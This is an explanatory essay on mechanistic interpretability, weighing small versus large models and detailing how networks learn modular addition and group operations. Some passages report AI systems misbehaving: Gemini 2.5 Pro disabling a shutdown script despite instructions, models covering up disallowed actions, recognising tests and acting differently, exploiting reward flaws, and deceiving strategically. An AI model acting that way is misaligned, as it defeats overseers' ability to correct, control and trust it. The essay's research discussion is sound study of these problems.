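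Gao hopes that better metrics will lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Researchers could study it to learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur throughout the model and use them to design more efficient methods. A method that is too inefficient for frontier models could therefore still be essential, because it makes few assumptions about what researchers will find. The plan works only if each model has enough in common with the next larger one.

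### Useful instruments or a necessary first step

These arguments support two claims. The weaker is that small models are useful for interpretability research, and the stronger is that researchers must master small models before they can understand large ones.

Nanda made the weak claim in 2022. Gao gives small models a larger role but doesn't make the strong claim either, since the post also counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious interpretability. That method gives up some rigour so that it can be applied directly to frontier models.

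ARC thinks researchers probably have to start with networks of a few hundred parameters, but only if the goal is full understanding. This leaves open how much they could learn from a partial explanation of a large model.

Others make the claim with fewer qualifications. A commenter under Gao's post proposes going back to one-layer models and understanding them fully before moving on to two layers, then four. *Seeking feedback on my mechanistic interpretability research*, a plan to study a one-layer *TinyStories* model, argues that until researchers know what small language models are doing, they can't tell whether automated tools should look for reasoning, memorised information or something else in large ones.

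ARC blames the neglect of slightly complex models partly on confusion about what an explanation is. It acknowledges some earlier attempts at full understanding, including work on networks that do modular addition or check whether brackets balance, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding ARC's own networks. Large language models can easily do the same tasks as ARC's networks, so ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

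The criticism that researchers have neglected small models is fair, but it is less clear that they must understand these particular networks before they can understand language models. A language model might find the second-largest number by a different, tidier method. A network with very few neurons may have to use each one for several purposes, which could make it harder to explain than a slightly larger network. ARC has built a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that does the task for lists of ten with 99 per cent accuracy. ARC still can't fully explain the trained network, which has only 16. The hand-built network is easier to understand partly because people designed it.

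### The comparison with biology and neuroscience

Supporters of small models often point out that biologists learned a great deal from simple organisms. *The pea the mouse and the LLM*, an essay that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing, develops this comparison. Gregor Mendel studied heredity in peas because he could isolate their traits, cross the plants and count the results. Laboratory mice similarly let researchers run controlled experiments. In the essay's account, when a reporter asked Judah Folkman what his success in curing cancer in mice with drugs meant for cancer research, he claimed only that he could probably cure a mouse. The essay recommends the same modesty about small networks and acknowledges that many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

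Results in mice carry over to people as often as they do partly because the two species inherited many of the same genes from common ancestors. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so any mechanisms they share must come from something like similar data, architecture or training. A small transformer trained on ordinary text, as large language models are, is therefore a better candidate for the field's model organism than one trained on modular addition.

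Biologists use mice partly because they can't do the same experiments on people. Interpretability researchers who have a large model's weights don't face that limit, because they can switch off any part of the model, restore it and try again. Small networks are still simpler and take less compute, but researchers don't need them as substitutes the way biologists need mice.

Toy models have a long history in neuroscience. The Transmitter's essay traces it back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used models with one to three hidden neurons to show how neural circuits could carry out logical functions, such as detecting that one input is active and another isn't. More recently, researchers have found that networks of one to four neurons can solve many of the simple decision tasks used in laboratories. The essay questions the value of using Centaur, a language model with more than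 70 billion parameters, to model human behaviour on such tasks. Centaur has about 1,000 times as many connections as a fruit fly, which can make decisions and learn from rewards.

That criticism makes sense when a model serves as a theory of behaviour, because a simpler theory that fits equally well is better. But interpretability researchers want to know how a particular large network works, and a four-neuron network that gives the same answers may compute them differently. The Transmitter's essay also accepts that some phenomena appear only at scale. In deep vision networks, for instance, successive layers seem to represent edges, then shapes, then objects.

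The history of biology gives little support to the strong claim. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. They still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour, and they didn't put off studying mice and people until they could.

### Whether toy tasks are too convenient

Critics can object that researchers choose toy tasks they expect to solve. Modular addition has a neat mathematical structure that a network can exploit, but much of what language models do may have no such structure. Repeated success on toy tasks might show only that researchers chose tractable ones.

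A network trained on a simple task can still be hard to explain, as ARC's 432-parameter network shows. Toy models also don't have to learn invented tasks; Nanda's models, for example, learned from ordinary text and computer code. He advised researchers to look for inputs on which a model fails, because it is easy to invent an elaborate explanation for a simple behaviour.

Researchers can also start from a realistic model. *PIRAMID progress and plans* describes a programme that combines this with exact analysis of toy tasks. Researchers would take a model such as GPT-2 small and construct an analogue that is simple enough to analyse mathematically but at least as complex as the original and about as good at generalising. Starting from a real model makes it harder to choose only convenient problems, but researchers would still have to show that the original works the same way as the analogue.

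### Whether anyone could hold a full explanation

Another objection is to the goal of full understanding itself. A commenter under Gao's post first considers one possible meaning of it, that a person can answer any question about an AI system without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all. Even at one word per 1,000 parameters, an explanation of a trillion-parameter model would be a billion words long.

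Perhaps the person could look up the relevant details for each question instead. The commenter replies that the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong, which again requires knowing the whole network.

A defender of ambitious work could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this goal but now thinks real networks make it difficult. In self-repair, for example, other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one part. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call this more modest goal ambitious interpretability. Even so, they like most of the research under that name and want it to continue, partly because much of it seems more likely to apply to future systems.

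In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers a similar objection, that as systems grow, accurate explanations of them become too complex to be useful. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but a weaker reason to expect full understanding, which biologists don't have of any animal.

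Another commenter defends ambitious work by pointing to a weakness of pragmatic methods. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and then train or select models to reduce it, they may produce models that hide it. A deeper understanding might let them correct the underlying problem. This commenter would judge a line of research by what it could achieve with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its results look very limited now.

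ARC's approach avoids the problem of human memory because nobody would have to hold the explanation in their head. ARC wants an algorithm that uses a network's structure to estimate quantities of interest, such as the probability of a rare output. It accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this, and it drops the condition that a person should be able to answer the questions without relying on another system.

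432 parameters fit on a single page, so the limits of memory can't explain why small networks remain so difficult to understand. Mastering small models as a first step towards fully understanding large ones makes sense only if such understanding is possible. Even if it isn't, researchers could still use small models to test methods and to look for mechanisms that recur in larger ones.

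## The case for working on large models directly

Researchers work directly on large models for different reasons. Some expect large networks to have an internal order that would make them manageable despite their size. Others think partial understanding is enough to help with safety problems that today's models already pose. Some sceptics doubt that reverse engineering is the right goal for a network of any size.

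### Structure that might make large networks manageable

A large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features, so a complete list of its features would be too long for anyone to read. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah points out that people can understand a database with millions of entries if the entries follow a pattern, and he hopes that a network's features do too.

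The simplest pattern is a family of features that differ in one respect. An image model may have many curve detectors, for example, each tuned to a different angle. The weights that connect them also vary regularly with the angle, so a researcher who understands one detector and how the family varies more or less understands them all. Some language models also seem to have families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had neurons for 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, one description with blanks for the token and the language would cover all 20,000.

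Olah also hopes to find larger structures, comparable to the organs of a body. In earlier experiments on vision models with parallel branches, similar neurons ended up in the same branch without being assigned to it. Models without branches showed similar groupings in their connections. If related features generally connect more strongly to each other than to unrelated ones, researchers could use the weights to map a network and study its regions before its individual features.

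This plan still begins with small pieces, but they are pieces of the large network itself. Starting with high-level claims about a network is risky because it is easy to find evidence for a mistaken one. Suppose a researcher expects a vision model to contain a dog-head detector and looks for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The probe may succeed at a layer that has no such detector, because the layer's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well. Tracing the circuit would show whether the layer has a dog-head detector or only detectors for the parts. Olah wants researchers to be able to check higher-level claims against circuits, though he doesn't want them to work at this level forever, just as programmers don't write everything in machine code.

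For safety, the eventual aim is to support claims such as "a model will never lie". A complete set of features might let researchers go through everything the model could do. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

The plan depends on dealing with superposition first. Overlapping unrelated features causes the least interference, but it would hide the organisation researchers hope to find. Most of the essay's examples therefore come from vision models. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the best known of those models, and that researchers can study networks without untangling them first.

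Even if a network were neatly organized, the plan would fall short of its safety goal. Families save work because a researcher can skip most of their members, but some of the skipped members might break the pattern, and a claim that a model will never do something has to account for those exceptions.

Researchers could also cope with scale by having AI systems do the interpreting. Olah accepts that this may be necessary but would prefer people to do the analysis if they can. His objection is partly aesthetic, and he compares automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow in full. He also worries about relying on AI to audit AI, since interpretability might then fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

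### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it is disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and lists the obstacles. Superposition can spread across layers, sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Some researchers train networks to be interpretable from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become efficient enough for frontier models.

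Models have also become harder to study. Much of their important behaviour now involves long written reasoning, tool use and many turns of conversation, whereas earlier work could often examine a single next-token prediction.

The team also had a positive reason to change, because more capable models sometimes recognise that they are being tested or exploit flaws in how their developers reward them. Earlier models showed little of this behaviour, so researchers could only speculate about it.

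The DeepMind team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several. It doesn't rule it out or want everyone to stop attempting it, but argues that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. The team thinks this partly because it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well, and because it wants results within about ten years. In December 2025 the team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to give special weight to work that would be useful by then.

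If AGI comes soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models. Gao expects the opposite. The team replies that a very different kind of AI would undermine almost all experimental safety research, and that it is hard to tell in advance which basic science would still apply.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team's main concern is that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Accuracy improved, but the team couldn't say how this affected what the autoencoders could do. It now believes it would have learned faster by trying them on practical tasks.

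A focused project now starts from a goal that would help with future AI, which the team calls a North Star. Since nobody can experiment on future models, the researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should track progress towards the goal. One of the team's examples goes roughly like this:

1. The broad aim is to find out how well aligned future models are.
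2. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when they recognise a test.
3. The proxy task is to take a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour.
4. The researchers check that the model changed because it no longer recognised the test, and not because they had disrupted it in some other way.

Researchers judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to their ultimate goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.

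They then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, and steering. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations to strengthen a concept, or subtracting it to weaken the concept. They develop a new method only when the existing ones fail. Nanda draws on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering with a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts suppressed the model's awareness of being tested better than more complex methods did.

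Researchers studying Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took this preference for simplicity so far that they didn't examine the model's activations at all. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

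The team also allows projects that start from curiosity but limits them, ideally to two weeks. Every few days the researchers check whether they have found anything interesting. At the end they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have learned, and they may choose it after the fact. If they can't find one, the team recommends dropping the project or extending it once, again with a time limit.

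The DeepMind team advises people to explore settings that resemble future systems in important ways. It doesn't count toy models, GPT-2 small or specially built model organisms among these settings, because a researcher could easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It still thinks projects that use them can be great, but expects such projects to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task than others.

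This is almost the opposite of ARC's approach, which is to master tiny networks first. On the pragmatic view, even a complete explanation of ARC's 432-parameter network would need to prove useful for some further task.

### Results without understanding

One objection to proxy tasks is that they can reward results that involve no understanding. A steering vector can succeed at such a task even if the people using it don't know why it works or when it would stop working.

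The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it admits to itself that it should lie. Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, to test their methods on different data, and to replace a task that no longer measures progress toward the goal.

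It also points out that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Researchers can also test their understanding by making predictions. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and researchers can check whether it does.

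That answers only part of the objection, because a successful prediction supports one claim about a model and leaves most of the network unexplained. It can't rule out a second mechanism that takes over on unfamiliar inputs, the kind of mechanism supporters of ambitious interpretability most want to know about.

The two camps disagree about how to measure progress as well as about model size. Gao wants stricter measures of how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. The DeepMind team would judge even full reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks, and says it would welcome a highly complex method that verifiably worked.

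### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

Another objection is that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity. A commenter under the pragmatic post points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. A rule that research must prove useful within ten years might have discouraged both. In 2023, Olah similarly thought that researchers in such a young field would learn more by following their own tastes than by working backwards from safety goals.

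The DeepMind team concedes that this might be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. They also describe the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue, so it doesn't require anyone to abandon a hard problem. Another participant replied to the commenter that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work.

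Newton and Darwin are weak evidence because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded and forget the rest. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are a more useful comparison, since the DeepMind team considers them unusually successful at exploratory work. The Anthropic researchers tend to pick an interesting question and try whatever methods seem promising until they understand the answer. They find objective tasks useful for checking an idea at the end, but not especially helpful before then. This is only one group, but its record suggests that researchers can leave the practical test until late, as long as they run one.

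### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term plan to understand models fully, as Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

The case for better monitoring also rests on OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Anthropic team therefore wants to improve and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

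In some of the incidents that motivated the work on causes, models tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision, but the model's own account of either may not be reliable.

Lindsey also wants interpretability to help developers anticipate the effects of training. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one reason the team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise from their training. The team now studies thinking at several levels of abstraction, so a project needn't begin with the smallest components.

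The DeepMind team changed course partly because full reverse engineering had gone badly. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency and would hold even if the work on decomposition were going well, so the announcement is only weak evidence that the older plan has failed. It is still a setback for the plan in Olah's essay, because the team that was doing its foundational work now puts other work first.

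### Doubts about reverse engineering at any scale

Stephen Casper judges interpretability by whether it gives engineers tools to find and fix problems in real systems. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from 2023, he criticises the field's reliance on toy problems. When a network does something simple, a person can guess the likely algorithm and look for it. With a large model, the hard part is finding the right hypothesis, and success on easy tasks is little evidence that researchers can do that. Casper compares the general problem to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, which is very hard for anything complicated.

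Casper also trained two small networks on data labelled according to secret rules and challenged researchers to work out the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles later that year. Their success shows that researchers can sometimes explain a network without knowing its task in advance, but not that they could do so with a large model, which may not follow any rule short enough to write down.

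In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts accepts part of this criticism. He wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems meant to show off a method in the hope that someone else will find a use for it. But he rejects the broader view that AI is a branch of engineering and can manage without deep theories. He compares that view to telling epidemiologists they don't need genetics.

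He also disputes the claim that interpretability hasn't improved any models. One of his examples is the induction head, whose discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer models, so this example also suggests that toy models can be useful to engineers.

A related argument appeals to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. If this observation holds here, improvements based on interpretability may not last. Potts replies that such improvements don't have to build in human knowledge. For example, researchers studied how transformers keep track of the order of tokens, found the limits of the early method, and developed better ones that helped models handle much longer texts. But Potts calls this interpretability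 only in a broad sense, so it is better evidence for studying networks carefully than for reverse engineering them.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie examines the ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI and finds most of them unconvincing. He criticises the plan to search a model's features for dangerous ones, because a feature isn't dangerous in itself. If one responds to pictures of guns, the model may simply be able to recognise a gun. The danger depends on how the whole system uses its features, so a complete list of them wouldn't be enough. This criticism applies less to Olah's plan than to a bare list, because his plan includes the circuits that connect the features, but those circuits would also need explaining.

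Potts calls the charge that interpretability isn't helping with safety the hardest-hitting on his list. In August 2025, he had no success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations played a part. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months later came closer to a success story, although it relied on simple steering and a very incomplete understanding of the model.

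If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on huge amounts of adversarial testing for now. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Models that recognise tests, or do more of their reasoning without writing it out, are early signs that he may be right.

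Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that complex systems often can't be reduced to a few simple mechanisms, and that there may be no way to compress a model's terabytes of data into an explanation a person could grasp. Meteorologists, for example, predict the weather without following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns across a model's activations that correspond to properties such as honesty, then use them to monitor or control the model without explaining every neuron and circuit.

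One risk of this approach, which the dog-head detector illustrates, is that a probe can find a pattern the model doesn't use as a unit. Olah also argues that the lower-level theory is worth having even when a higher-level one works. The ideal gas law describes a gas well without tracking its molecules, but it fails when the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that takes a finer-grained theory. Such exceptions matter in safety, where a method that works on ordinary inputs may fail on the rare ones that cause harm. Representation engineering could still be the better choice if nobody can develop the finer theory in time.

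### Factual questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values and patience, such as how long to wait for a deeper theory. The rest depends on questions of fact:

- Has anyone fully explained a trained network, even a tiny one, and how quickly does the difficulty grow with size?
- Can researchers tell when an explanation is complete, or at least complete enough to rule out a hidden mechanism?
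- Do large models store their features in superposition, as toy models suggested?
- Do a large model's features form families and regions, or would a full description be almost as long as the model itself?
- Has work on the internals of large models solved safety problems that prompting, ordinary testing and reading the model's reasoning could not?
- Does a partial explanation remain reliable when a model meets unfamiliar inputs?
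- Do the mechanisms that researchers find in small models reappear in large ones, and do they work in the same way there?
- Do methods that succeed on small networks also work on frontier models at a reasonable cost?
- Will the first truly dangerous AI systems resemble today's language models closely enough for current findings to apply?

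## How far networks that do simple arithmetic have been explained

Modular addition is the task on which researchers have come closest to completely explaining a trained network. Nanda and colleagues said their 2023 study demonstrated that it is "possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks". Other teams have since trained similar networks, found what looked like different algorithms in them, and disagreed about whether the algorithms really differ.

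### The task and the delayed jump

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and represents each number as a vector with 128 entries. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. At about epoch 10,000, its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

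The networks didn't grok without some pressure such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. Training examples also have to be scarce. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 97 on only 20 per cent of the pairs, because networks trained on more pairs generalise without the delay.

### Addition as rotation

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It has to learn an arrangement of the numbers that makes addition easy. According to Nanda and colleagues, it places them around a circle.

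Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each pair of values gives a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a number moves its point round by the angle w. After 113 such moves the point is back where it started, just as modular addition requires.
2. Combine the two points using the angle-addition identities:
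   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
   The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the network can store them in its output weights.
4. Add up the results for several frequencies. The total is the logit for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the correct answer.

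For a smaller example, take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With k = 1, w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities in step 2 combine these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for the number 1. Steps 3 and 4 then give these scores:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
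| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. A second frequency increases the margin to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, the margin from a single frequency would be about 0.0015, which is a good reason for using several frequencies.

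### The evidence for this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to look for circles. The network's embeddings had significant strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later layers used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The weights that connect the MLP neurons to the logits had the same structure. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. When the team measured how strongly the neurons' activations matched each pattern, the results closely followed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as expected from step 2. The network produces about 1.4 million logits across all input pairs and possible answers. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of their variance.

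The team also ran ablations on the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, but removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise.

The explanation still had gaps. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fit the other 79 less well. The team also showed that products such as cos(wa)cos(wb) appear in the MLP's output, but didn't fully explain how ReLU neurons, which can't multiply, produce them. In 2024 Yip and colleagues proposed that the neurons jointly approximate an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips.

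### What the algorithm reveals about grokking

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two measures that track the algorithm as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when these frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

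For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although performance on new pairs barely changed. That performance then jumped as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The team could use these measures to explain the jump in hindsight, but had no way to predict when it would happen.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) provides more striking evidence that a network can contain an algorithm its behaviour doesn't show. The researchers trained MLPs on data with so many wrong labels that the networks couldn't generalise. They then extracted the phase of each neuron's wave (where its peaks fall) and used these phases to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.40 per cent for the originals. The paper concludes that grokking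 sharpens an existing algorithm. Some of that accuracy must come from the clean waves the researchers supplied, but they could not have guessed the phases.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and reported that similar networks often use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which just adds the vectors for the two numbers.

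The clock requires multiplying the two inputs in the attention layer, which a network with constant attention can't do. The team found that the network used the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. This method needs absolute values but no multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

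The two algorithms predict different logits. For each frequency, the clock gives c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), and the pizza gives it

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 all equal 1. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases, but the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The points for 6 and 2 lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart.

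When the team kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With one circle, the network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, because it failed on pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite each other on the circle. Three circles raised accuracy to 91.4 per cent, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

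Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. But neither algorithm described most of the networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

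### Whether there are really two algorithms

The clock and pizza algorithms are harder to tell apart than these results suggest. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain 81 per cent of the variance in its logits. The 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported is well above that, but a network that follows only the pizza formula could produce a figure of around 80 per cent, which looks like good support for the clock.

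Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to work out a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, a neuron's wave narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and combining several frequencies leaves only one number that fits them all. The match is approximate because the networks' method also works when the modulus is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

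This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The team confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and MLPs. But the account covers both the clock and pizza algorithms, so it doesn't identify which one a particular network uses. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every available frequency, but adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces this to a handful, and the team doesn't know why.

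In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied the values entering each group, before ReLU. These values would trace a circle if attention had already added the angles, as in the clock, but fill a disc if it had only added the points, as in the pizza. They found a disc in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, with little difference between ordinary and constant attention.

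This is strong evidence about the first stage of the computation, but the networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues' pizza example scored 0.17 and their clock example 0.85 on a measure of how little the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored at least 0.976. Networks can therefore produce clock-like outputs, even if some of them compute them from a disc. The new networks were also trained on 90 per cent of the pairs modulo 59, so they are only indirect evidence about the original network, which was trained on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113.

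The use of waves, at least, appears in quite different architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network computes cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) in its last layer, with errors below 1 per cent at two of its frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains where the frequencies come from in a two-layer network. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and its random starting weights determine which one wins.

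### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle, which a network can learn to identify. Unlike in addition, the order of the two shuffles can change the result.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn the same general algorithm for every group. Mathematicians can represent the members of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Multiplying them gives the angle-addition identities, and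 the comparison gives 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

The team tested this on an MLP with one hidden layer trained on the five-card shuffles. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest didn't increase the loss. The team could also recover the product matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activations. When they trained more networks on seven groups, all the networks seemed to use the algorithm, but those that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different sets of matrices.

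In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in one trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that its neurons instead check simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether the first card ends up in fifth place.

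To check whether two shuffles in a row move the first card to fifth place, a neuron has to compare the place where the first shuffle puts that card with the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to fifth. The answer is yes if the two places match. The neuron can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the same values with opposite signs for the other, so that the two values add up to zero only when the places match. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches. The answers for all 25 combinations of card and place together identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that send a given card to a given place form a set called a coset.

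Stander and colleagues tested the idea by altering 128 trained networks. Reversing the signs of the values for one shuffle should stop matching places from cancelling out, and accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to zero. As predicted, reversing the signs for both shuffles made no difference. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect every mismatch, and the loss fell to a tiny fraction of its original value. They also proved that the logits of a network that counts shared cosets will correlate with those of the matrix algorithm, so comparing logits couldn't show which account was right.

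### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier explanations had identified something real but missed part of the mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues had left open how the ReLU neurons carried out the multiplication. Stander and colleagues hadn't explained the exact values of the weights, and many sets of weights would fit their description but give wrong answers.

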